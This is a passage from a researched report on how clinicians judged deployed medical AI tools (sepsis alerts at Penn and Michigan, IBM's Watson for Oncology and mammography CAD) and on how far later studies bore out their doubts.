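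So the evidence confirms that the nurses' workload from alerts had gone up, and leaves open whether the model had become less accurate.

### What clinicians at Penn thought of a different model

Unlike Michigan, the University of Pennsylvania published a survey of its staff about a sepsis model it had built for its own hospitals. The model, Early Warning System 2.0, was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and it used 587 features of each patient's record. The hospitals chose a threshold expected to produce about ten alerts a day across three sites. When the model flagged a patient, nurses saw an alert in the record, doctors and other prescribing staff received a text message, and the team had to examine the patient.

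Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed staff at one hospital over six weeks in late 2016, five months after the alerts began. They sent questions within six hours of each of 362 alerts and again after 48 hours. Nurses answered the first survey for 50% of alerts, and providers (the prescribing staff) answered it for 30%.

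| Answers to the first survey | Nurses (180) | Providers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new after the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Ginestra and colleagues conclude that clinicians generally had a poor opinion of the system. A conference version of the survey, *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System*, reports that they thought so because the alerts responded to irrelevant findings or to abnormalities that staff already knew about.

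Some of these opinions can be checked against the same model's measured performance. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues, 2019) reports a positive predictive value of 29%. Only 11% of the flagged patients met the study's criteria for severe sepsis or septic shock when the alert fired, but 30% did within 48 hours. Clinicians who dismissed an alert because they saw no sepsis would usually have been right about the patient's condition at that moment, but some would have been dismissing a correct prediction. In the conference version, the share of providers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours. We would expect this rise if some alerts looked better in hindsight, but only 30 providers answered the later survey.

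The nurses' 13% is close to the 11% who actually met the criteria, but the match is fragile, so I would not make much of it.

The conference version reported that 38% of 132 nurses, or about 50, thought the patient had sepsis. The final paper reported 13% of 180 nurses, or about 23. Adding respondents cannot reduce the count, so the researchers must have changed how they classified the answers or which ones they included.

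The clinicians' view of whether the alert helped fits the outcomes fairly well. Giannini and colleagues compared eight months of live alerts with nearly six months in which the model ran silently. Once the alerts were live, staff ordered somewhat more lactate tests and gave more fluids, but they gave antibiotics no sooner, and deaths did not change significantly. The alerts may have had one benefit that staff could not easily have seen at the bedside. Among flagged patients whom staff did not already seem to suspect of having sepsis, the median time to transfer to intensive care fell from 24 hours to 8. However, that result came from a before-and-after comparison, and survival did not improve.

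The model's largest weakness was that it missed about three in four sepsis cases. The survey could not have revealed this, because it was sent only after an alert had fired.

### Complaints at other hospitals

Later complaints resemble those at Penn. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) surveyed 80 trainee doctors at an academic health system about a sepsis alert and an accompanying tool that advised on treatment. Only 18 found the alert helpful. Of the 67 who found one or both tools unhelpful, 75% said the tools often fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, 69% said the alert was redundant because the right orders were already in place, and 67% said there were too many alerts.

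The complaint about redundancy is the most informative of these because it matches the lateness that Kamran and colleagues found in version 1 of Epic's model. A similar complaint from Michigan's doctors in 2019 would have anticipated one of the most serious findings about the model. By 2026, though, a trainee could have read about the problem before noticing it.

Complaints about too many alerts can have a cause outside the prediction model. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a separate sepsis alert in the intensive care unit of Michigan's children's hospital. Between November 2019 and January 2020, it fired 895 times for 406 patients, and 54% of those alerts were repeats. A year later, it fired 925 times for 140 patients, an average of between six and seven times each. Muting repeats would have roughly halved the interruptions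 in the first period without changing how the hospital identified sepsis.

Opinions of the alerts are mixed. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of health professionals' views, reports complaints about false alarms, alert fatigue and opaque algorithms. Some staff valued a prediction when the patient's signs were unclear, or when the alert came with a specific action to take.

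### Alerts that nurses felt they had to follow

Some nurses say they have acted on sepsis alerts they believed were wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023, describes one such case involving Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but she was sure the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She understood the hospital's rules to require a blood test unless a doctor agreed to skip it, and thought she could be disciplined if she refused and was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test was negative.

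UC Davis replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that nurses should use their own judgment and contact the doctor. It said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. The hospital's account of its policy and Beebe's account of how she understood it may both be accurate. If so, the policy did not help her, because she did not feel free to use it.

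Her objection was specific, and it has some support because Epic's first model performed worse at hospitals with more cancer patients. However, the alert she received may have come from a different model.

Adam Hart, a nurse, was working in a Nevada emergency department when the computer flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). The hospital's protocol called for a rapid infusion of fluids, but Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not handle it. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused until a doctor stepped in. Scientific American reports that the doctor gave dopamine to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid, while the Manila Bulletin's earlier *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* says she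 received fluids slowly.

On either account, Hart was objecting to the treatment. The woman may well have had sepsis, and a perfectly accurate model would have led to the same disagreement. The case is good evidence that a nurse can prevent harm from a protocol, but it does not show that Hart spotted a fault in the model.

The only figures on how often nurses face this pressure come from a union, National Nurses United, which surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. In the survey, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The question covered staffing as well as treatment, and nurses' unions have campaigned against such tools, so the survey is a poor guide to how common the problem is with sepsis alerts.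 It does suggest that Beebe was not alone. When nurses comply with alerts they believe are false, the hospital's records show agreement, so anyone checking overrides for signs of a faulty model will miss these nurses' doubts.

Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

### Was the distrust at Michigan justified?

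The nurses' reports led the hospital to make a dated decision before the validation was published. The reports' original wording is not public, and it is unclear whether the researchers had begun their analysis by then. The validation was independent of Epic and found that the model performed well below the company's claims. Singh chaired the committee that switched the alerts off, so he was not a detached outsider, but the results do not depend on the events of 2020.

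The case is weakest as evidence that the nurses had suspected the problems the validation found. They reported that alerts had risen to a level they could not cope with. The validation, using data from before the rise, found that the model missed most patients with sepsis and that most of its alerts were false. The nurses' complaint could not have been about the missed patients, because those patients triggered no alerts. The false alerts are a closer match, and some nurses may well have thought that most alerts were wrong. But complaining about a sudden increase implies that the earlier level was bearable, even though nearly nine in ten alerts were already false then. The complaint would also have been reasonable if every alert had been correct, since a short-staffed ward can have more true alerts than it can answer.

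The nurses' doubts led to the pause and to the count of alerts, but there is no evidence that they caused the validation. According to the only available account, the validation came from Singh's curiosity about vendors.

By the definition used here, the Michigan case is not an established example of justified distrust. The nurses correctly reported a different problem, and the hospital acted within weeks, without waiting for anyone to measure the model's accuracy. The hospital does not seem to have treated the pause as a judgment on the model. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, but in November 2021, five months after publishing the validation, Singh still described Michigan's alert threshold in the present tense: "We use an alerting threshold of 6."

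## What was wrong with Watson for Oncology, and who found it?

Unlike nurses at Michigan, who complained about the number of alerts, doctors who complained about Watson for Oncology objected to its advice, and some could name the drug it had got wrong. IBM named the tool after the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and began selling the tool to hospitals about three years later.

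Watson for Oncology took the details of a patient's cancer and returned a list of possible treatments. It didn't estimate the patient's risk of anything, so it was not a clinical prediction model. Sensitivity, PPV and AUROC don't apply to it, because all three compare a model's output with whether the patient had the condition. A treatment recommendation is good if patients who follow it live longer or suffer less than they otherwise would have, and finding that out takes a clinical trial or years of follow-up. By September 2017, IBM had run no clinical trial of the tool and finished no study of its effect on patients.

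### Where the recommendations came from

At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, nurse Jean Thompson spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into the system. When she clicked "Ask Watson", the software listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended). This description comes from *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of an investigation that the medical news site STAT published in September 2017.

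Doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had decided which treatments went in which colour. A couple of dozen of them chose which facts about a patient the software should consider and which treatment each kind of patient should get. STAT's reporters watched a session in which three oncologists and five IBM engineers had to choose a treatment for patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist said it was hard to know whether something belonged in green when there was no evidence, but the group went ahead and assigned the colours.

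The software learned from the preferences of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, not from patients' outcomes. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this as "a very unapologetic bias", arguing that the judgment of doctors who had treated thousands of patients was the next best thing to a randomized trial. That position is reasonable for rare cancers, where trials are scarce.

The software also searched the medical literature and displayed articles beside its recommendations, but the articles did not determine the recommendations. That may explain a mismatch noticed by Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea. For some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, the tool recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy normally used only for cancer that has, and cited a study of patients whose cancer had reached the lymph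 nodes. Kang could not find out why the tool recommended the drug, because it displayed no reasons for its recommendations. He recognized that the study was about different patients, but a doctor without his training might have taken the citation as proof.

### What IBM told its customers

IBM marketed Watson for Oncology as more powerful than it was. One sales representative said it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias from the New York hospital. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

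Some customers believed they were getting much more than one hospital's opinion. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter told patients that the tool was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, thought its database covered how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. Neither description was correct, and the mistake could affect how closely a doctor checked the advice. A doctor who disagrees with the software has much more reason to give way if she thinks it has compared treatment results from around the world than if she knows it reflects the views of a few colleagues in New York.

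STAT found no independent study of whether the tool worked. The research on it consisted of conference abstracts, and every study but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both. IBM responded to the investigation with a web page called "Watson and Cancer: Get the Facts" (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation*).

### The slides of June and July 2017

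Ten months later, STAT reported that people inside IBM had reached harsher conclusions before the first investigation appeared. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes parts of two slide presentations from June and July 2017. Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, wrote them, and they circulated widely among the division's managers. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

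Norden mainly blamed the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, which were patients they had made up. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had asked a statistician how many were needed. Some of the system's advice departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a standard American reference. The doctors abroad who called the tool too American were therefore only partly right, because some of its advice was unusual in the United States too.

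Using invented cases may have been reasonable. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that it first used real patients' records, in 2014, and that IBM then decided synthetic cases would work better because old records reflect old treatments. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at the hospital, had told STAT in 2017 that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week. A system trained on the previous five years of patients would have recommended the older drugs. But invented cases need checking against real ones to see whether they cover the combinations of illness, age and past treatment that doctors see. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford specialist in medical informatics, told STAT that he would want to see such validation.

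IBM also gave customers a different account of the training. Product information on its website in February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases". In 2018, about two months before STAT published the slides, John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, said at an IBM event that the system had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their results. A year later, Nathan Levitan, IBM's chief medical officer for oncology, said in an interview for The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology* that IBM did not train the tool on historical records. He said IBM used synthetic cases on purpose, and he presented this as a protection against bias.

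The slides also contain the bluntest complaint from a customer, a doctor at Jupiter who told IBM executives that the product was "a piece of s—" and no use for most patients. The doctor said the hospital had bought it partly for the publicity and partly in the hope that IBM would eventually deliver what it had promised. Doctors at Jupiter were milder in public. Sujal Shah, an oncologist there, told STAT that one of the tool's suggestions was "fine", and that the articles it supplied had given him more confidence in a treatment his team had already chosen. Gizmodo interviewed him within days of one of Norden's presentations, in a conversation that IBM had arranged. He said the tool sometimes served as an extra opinion when the hospital's doctors disagreed. Nobody has identified the doctor in the slides, who may have been a colleague with a lower opinion of the tool, but Jupiter's public statements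 did not show how strong the doubt there was.

### The patient with severe bleeding

Norden's most alarming example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The tool recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, which can cause fatal haemorrhage. The drug's US label carries a boxed warning, the strongest kind, against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

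The man was probably invented. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. Levitan said in 2019 that IBM's quality checks had found the "isolated" errors described in news reports and corrected them before they reached a patient. Both statements come from the organisations that built the tool, and no outside body seems to have checked them. Levitan's account is also hard to reconcile with the slides, according to which customers, as well as IBM's specialists, found bad recommendations.

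Nobody has reported that the tool harmed a patient. Some news coverage made a stronger claim. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, wrote that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive cited STAT as saying that none had died. STAT had written only that the documents did not mention any harm. The slides critiqued a product, and Norden had not followed up patients. If a hospital had given a patient a slightly worse drug on the tool's advice, and the patient had died of cancer a year later, probably nobody would have connected the death to the drug.

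Watson could also make a dangerous suggestion for a real patient. *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (CPH Post, October 2017) reported on a test of the tool at Rigshospitalet, a leading hospital in Copenhagen. Leif Panduro Jensen, who headed the hospital's cancer centre, said the tool had suggested drugs that the patient must never have again because they would be fatal. The doctors did not follow the advice.

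In response to the 2018 story, IBM said it had learned from continuous feedback and had released 11 updates in a year, adding national guidelines for several cancers. It told Fortune that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation" of the product. The slides were a year old, so the complaint about timing was fair. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the tool provided safe options but that the treating doctor had to make the decision. By this argument, an unsafe recommendation does little harm if a doctor who knows better reads it first.

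### What agreement with doctors can show

Without trials, IBM and its customers relied on concordance, the rate at which a tool's recommendations match the treating doctors' choices. Researchers typically measure it by entering the details of past patients into the software and comparing its advice with what the doctors decided. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and found concordance rates from 23.2% to 95.83%. The lowest rate came from a study of 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, and the highest from a Chinese study of seven kinds of cancer.

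A concordance rate, whether high or low, doesn't show whether the tool is any good. If a tool agrees with a hospital's doctors on 96 patients out of 100, it can change treatment for at most four of them, so for nearly everyone its benefit is limited to saving time or reassuring the doctor. That reassurance is misplaced if the tool and the doctors both recommend an outdated treatment. If the rate is 33%, the tool may be wrong about two patients in three, or the doctors may be, or both treatments may be acceptable but differ because the two countries follow different guidelines. Measuring concordance assumes the doctors' choice is correct, even though such a tool is meant to help when doctors choose badly.

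Cost and drug supply also cause disagreements unrelated to medical judgment. South Korean researchers reported in 2017 that their national insurance system did not cover the treatment the tool most often recommended for breast cancer. Wu and colleagues found that agreement was generally lower for patients with limited access to the recommended drugs, older patients, and patients with advanced disease.

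The rules for counting a match can raise the concordance figure. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice appeared in either the green or the middle category. A tool that lists several treatments per patient has several chances to match. In the slides, Norden criticized the concordance studies more broadly as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

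A study at Manipal Hospitals in India shows how much reported agreement can depend on the method. It covered 638 breast cancer patients and reported that the tool agreed with the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss cases together, 93% of the time. The researchers left out some kinds of breast cancer. They also calculated agreement twice, and the oncologists could change their preferred treatments in between. That may have been fair if better drugs had appeared since the original decisions, but a hospital considering the tool would want to know how often it agreed with doctors the first time. The 96% agreement that IBM advertised also came from Manipal and, according to DocCheck, was for lung cancer.

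*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found that Watson and doctors at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai agreed on 91% of 250 patients with colorectal cancer. The rate was 94% for stage II colon cancer but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer, so an overall rate can hide frequent disagreement about one type of patient. Several South Korean pilots found about 40% agreement. One was *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), which studied 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center.

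Doctors in Copenhagen tried the tool on 31 cases. About a third of its recommendations matched the treatment the hospital would have given, and about a third were acceptable but not what the doctors would have chosen. The doctors considered the remaining third completely wrong. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The doctors attributed much of the disagreement to the tool's reliance on American studies, some of which they considered weak. They had more trust in research based on Denmark's national registries, which record every cancer patient. This might explain why the tool chose a different chemotherapy, but it doesn't explain why it recommended a drug that would have killed the patient.

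### A blinded comparison in Bangkok

In the most informative comparison, oncologists judged the doctors' choices as well as the tool's, which avoids the main flaw of concordance. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues studied patients treated at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok in 2017 and 2018. The treating doctors had not seen the tool's advice. The researchers later ran the cases through the software and paired each of its green recommendations with the treatment the patient had received. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was which.

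| Panel's judgment | Pairs (of 313) |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not reviewed | 166 |
| Different, both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the hospital's treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel therefore rejected Watson's treatment in 75 pairs (24%) and the hospital's in 47 (15%). The gap came mostly from lung cancer, where the panel rejected 24 of Watson's 88 treatments and only 9 of the hospital's. The counts were closer in breast cancer, where it rejected 36 of Watson's 126 treatments and 33 of the hospital's. When the panel found both treatments acceptable but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the hospital's 14 times.

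The comparison was biased in the hospital's favour, because "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice. But the researchers helped the tool by leaving out cases where the drugs it recommended were not available in Thailand. They included IBM employees, who had no obvious reason to make the product look worse. The result suggests that the tool was worse than the hospital's specialists, but not absurdly so, and that its recommendations would sometimes have been better than theirs.

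The panel's notes include a recommendation much like the one in Norden's slides. The tool proposed chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a patient with advanced lung cancer, and the panel rejected it because of the risk of bleeding and the cost. The tool proposed the same combination for another such patient, aged 70, and the panel accepted it and rejected the hospital's treatment, which was radiation to relieve symptoms. An oncologist who distrusted every recommendation of bevacizumab would have been wrong about the second patient. In a case of rectal cancer, the panel found that both the tool's treatment and the hospital's were out of date.

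The tool tested in Bangkok may have differed from the one Norden criticised in 2017. IBM updated the software often, and many published studies don't report which version they used, so it is hard to tell whether the later changes made it safer.

In one study, Manipal's tumour board changed its decision for 13.6% of 1,000 patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer after seeing the tool's output, according to The ASCO Post. In 55% of those changes, the board cited recent evidence for a newer treatment. That could be a benefit, because a busy board can miss new research. But the figures don't show whether the patients did better, and the 13.6% would include any changes prompted by bad advice.

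### How hospitals responded

Rigshospitalet's cancer centre stopped working with IBM on the tool and decided not to buy it. Jensen told a Danish newspaper he was convinced that Watson or something like it was the future of cancer care, but that Watson was nowhere near ready to choose treatments at a specialised level. He had proposed that IBM give the tool continuous access to the newest European methods and then test it again, but IBM's development plans did not allow for that at the time. Researchers in the Netherlands told STAT that hospitals there had not signed up either, because the tool relied too heavily on the preferences of a few American doctors.

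Other hospitals kept the tool but used it lightly. At Jupiter it mostly confirmed what the doctors had already decided. Bumrungrad added local treatment practices to the software, and some of its oncologists then saw little point in consulting it. Nan Chen, who managed the programme, said they did not need a computer to repeat what they had just taught it. Gil Medical Center put the tool on a large screen in a room where patients met five doctors. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said the display made it easier for junior doctors to challenge their seniors. He also co-wrote the stomach cancer study, so the hospital knew how often its own specialists disagreed with the tool.

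UB Songdo, a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists, followed the advice most closely. Chen, whose company was the majority owner of that hospital too, said that its doctors followed the recommendations nearly 100% of the time and that the tool was incredibly beneficial there. The acceptance rate is not evidence of a benefit, because the doctors had little basis for rejecting a recommendation and would probably have accepted a bad one as well. Chen may still be right, since a general doctor who knows what New York specialists prefer could well choose better than one who doesn't. Memorial Sloan Kettering's assurance that the treating doctor would provide the clinical judgment offered the least protection in hospitals without cancer specialists, which were also the ones the tool could help most.

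It is unclear how many hospitals used Watson for Oncology. In November 2016, Fortune quoted a presenter at a demonstration as saying that about 100 hospitals used it. Ten months later, STAT counted just over 50 with agreements to use it. By July 2018 IBM was citing 230, but the full statement Morris quotes shows that this figure included hospitals using IBM's genomics products.

In August 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or shrunk their cancer projects with Watson, according to Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. Kelly replied that some of the coverage distorted and ignored facts. IBM later stopped selling Watson for Oncology, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell much of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The sale is weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice, because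 a company can sell a disappointing business for many reasons.

### The separate project at MD Anderson

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was using IBM's technology to build its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, while Memorial Sloan Kettering was training Watson for Oncology, the product that IBM sold. People often cite MD Anderson's failed project as proof that Watson for Oncology gave bad advice, though the two were different tools. Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) reports that MD Anderson had spent $62 million by the time it put the project on hold, after an audit found spending problems and a lack of focus.

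Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that the software had trouble reading medical records, with their abbreviations, errors and shorthand. Her team also could not get enough patient data to find new patterns. She said even 10,000 patients with lung cancer was not a very big number. The audit found violations of purchasing rules under her leadership. None of this shows that doctors doubted the system's recommendations, or that the recommendations were wrong.

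### Doubts outside IBM and inside it

The outside doctors' doubts about Watson for Oncology were more specific and better documented than the nurses' complaints at Michigan. By October 2017, Kang had described the misplaced taxane in public, Jensen had described the fatal drug, and Dutch and Danish researchers had objected to the reliance on one American hospital. STAT published Norden's slides in July 2018.

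It is less clear whether a test confirmed those doubts. The slides were a critical internal report, not a test. They are credible because IBM had no interest in exaggerating its own product's faults, although Norden had a reason to stress the need for data from real patients. His slides suggested that a data company called Cota could help supply it, and he left IBM to work there in August 2017. The blinded study in Bangkok was a test, though a customer ran it with IBM's staff. It supports the complaint that the tool's advice often did not suit hospitals elsewhere. No comparable study has measured how often the advice was dangerous, so that part of the doctors' distrust rests on individual examples.

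The Copenhagen doctors tried the tool with some hope and turned against it only when they saw the results, so theirs is a case of local validation that worked rather than a suspicion later confirmed. By the definition used here, the outside doctors' distrust of the tool's fit with local practice was justified, if one accepts a test in which the maker took part. Their doubts about its safety remain plausible but unproven.

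Customer complaints helped expose the faults. Norden cited them in his slides, and STAT based much of its first investigation on interviews with doctors. But neither Jensen nor Kang could have known how many training cases there were, or that one or two doctors had supplied the preferences for each cancer. IBM's staff did know, and several of them, including developers and oncologists, had told Norden in confidence that the product was "very limited".

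Those doubts did not lead to a test. Norden told IBM's managers that serious customers would want proof that the tool improved care, and that the tool as designed was unlikely to provide it. He warned that a rigorous study at that point "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst". The same month, DiSanzo told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took the product away. Shortly after leaving IBM, Norden defended its decision to sell the tool without a clinical trial, saying that nobody had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes.

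## Which other deployed tools did clinicians doubt, and how far were they proved right?

No outside body measured how often Watson for Oncology gave dangerous advice. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, has had far more scrutiny, including three American studies that each covered hundreds of thousands of examinations. Clinicians also doubted Babylon's British symptom checker and nH Predict, which forecasts how long American patients will need care after a hospital stay, but both have had much less scrutiny than CAD.

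### Computer-aided detection for mammograms

A radiologist using CAD is supposed to read the mammogram first. The software then marks areas that might be cancer, and the radiologist looks again and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. These older programs relied largely on visual features that engineers specified, while newer mammography AI learns its own features from large collections of images.

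The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. By 2001, supporters were making strong claims for the technology. Carl Vyborny of the University of Chicago told a conference that the best systems could detect 90% of all malignancies, according to Diagnostic Imaging. AuntMinnie's *CAD wins over mammographers* (2001) reported a study of almost 13,000 women in Texas in which CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled for further tests rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

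The 90% figure is for the software working alone. Radiologists would have found most of those cancers anyway, so the benefit depends on how many they would have missed and whether they would change their minds when the software marked one. In *Computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a talk that made the case against the technology, Given-Wilson (2004) said that the software marked 94% of the cancers radiologists had detected but only 52% to 77% of those they had missed. Several published estimates of the benefit had assumed that radiologists would act on every correct mark.

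American clinics bought CAD anyway. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Around 2005, Diagnostic Imaging reported that even expensive systems paid for themselves within three years. The Gray Sheet's *Promotion Of CAD’s Economic Advantages Critiqued In J-NCI Editorial* reports that a journal editorial suggested these payments might explain why CAD had spread despite inconclusive evidence.

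### What radiologists thought of the marks

Radiologists were complaining about the marks by 2001, when Diagnostic Imaging reported that they thought CAD did little more than send them back for a second read. A few years later Michael Linver, who directed mammography at a practice in New Mexico, calculated the burden for the same magazine. At two marks per examination, a radiologist reading 1,000 mammograms has to consider 2,000 marks, and about five of the women have cancer. That is 400 marks for each cancer, including the cancers the radiologist had already seen. Given-Wilson estimated that British readers would dismiss more than 1,000 false marks for each mark that ought to change a decision.

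David Gur, a professor of radiology at the University of Pittsburgh, told Diagnostic Imaging that some radiologists ignored a CAD mark unless it appeared at the same place in both views of the breast, and that others discounted every mark for a mass. They had reason to doubt the marks for masses in particular. CAD was good at finding calcifications, the tiny mineral deposits that can be an early sign of cancer, but much worse at finding masses. Gur strongly supported CAD, although his own study of 115,571 mammograms had found no significant change in the number of cancers detected.

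British mammogram readers had mixed views of ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection tool. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues watched them use it and talked to them afterwards (*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, 2005). The readers complained that the software made many distracting false marks and missed obvious features. They also said it had drawn their attention to subtle signs they might have overlooked, and some had called a woman back because of a mark.

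A survey mailed to American radiologists in 2006 and 2007 suggests that the sceptics were a minority. Ridley (2010), in *Many radiologists favor double reading over mammo CAD*, reports that 257 of them replied, or 71%. Of these, 55% thought CAD improved cancer detection and 65% thought it reduced recalls. The first large study soon found that CAD increased recalls.

### What the large studies found

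In April 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of screening at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, all using ImageChecker. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) gives the results for those seven.

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
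| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| PPV | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 84% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

When radiologists used the CAD software, they called back about 128 of every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 98 without it. The number of biopsies per 1,000 mammograms rose by nearly 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but the gain could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD belonged to women with cancer. Across all 43 facilities, after adjustment for differences among patients and among radiologists, the radiologists' AUROC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without.

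Hologic, which by then owned R2, disputed the study. Andy Smith, one of its managing directors, told Ridley that the women screened with and without CAD were too different to compare and that "virtually none" of the conclusions had statistical significance. He was wrong about the harms, because the fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were both far too large to be due to chance. Both also appeared in a comparison of the same seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD. He had a better argument about ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, which radiologists found somewhat more often with CAD. Smith counted this as a benefit, but Fenton replied that many of these tumours might grow too slowly ever to harm the patient. The study could not show which of them was right.

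Several radiologists also defended CAD. Stamatia Destounis, who worked at a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, told Diagnostic Imaging that the study "was set up to fail". Others pointed out that new users tend to call too many women back. Fenton answered that the facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months and leaving out the first three months made little difference.

Other studies were more favorable to CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet and colleagues in which single readers detected a larger share of cancers with CAD and recalled only slightly more women. In Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. It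 concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. Unlike the American studies, the trial was randomized, but it did not compare one reader with CAD to one reader without it, which was the choice most American clinics faced.

Fenton's group then looked at 1.6 million mammograms from seven states. They again found lower specificity and PPV with CAD, and no difference in sensitivity for invasive cancers (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*).

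The next study gave less support to the complaint that false marks led to needless recalls. Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read using CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 that they had read without it. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. By then, radiologists may have learned to disregard the false marks. A director of breast imaging in Michigan had told Diagnostic Imaging that experienced colleagues learned this quickly, while newer ones kept calling patients back.

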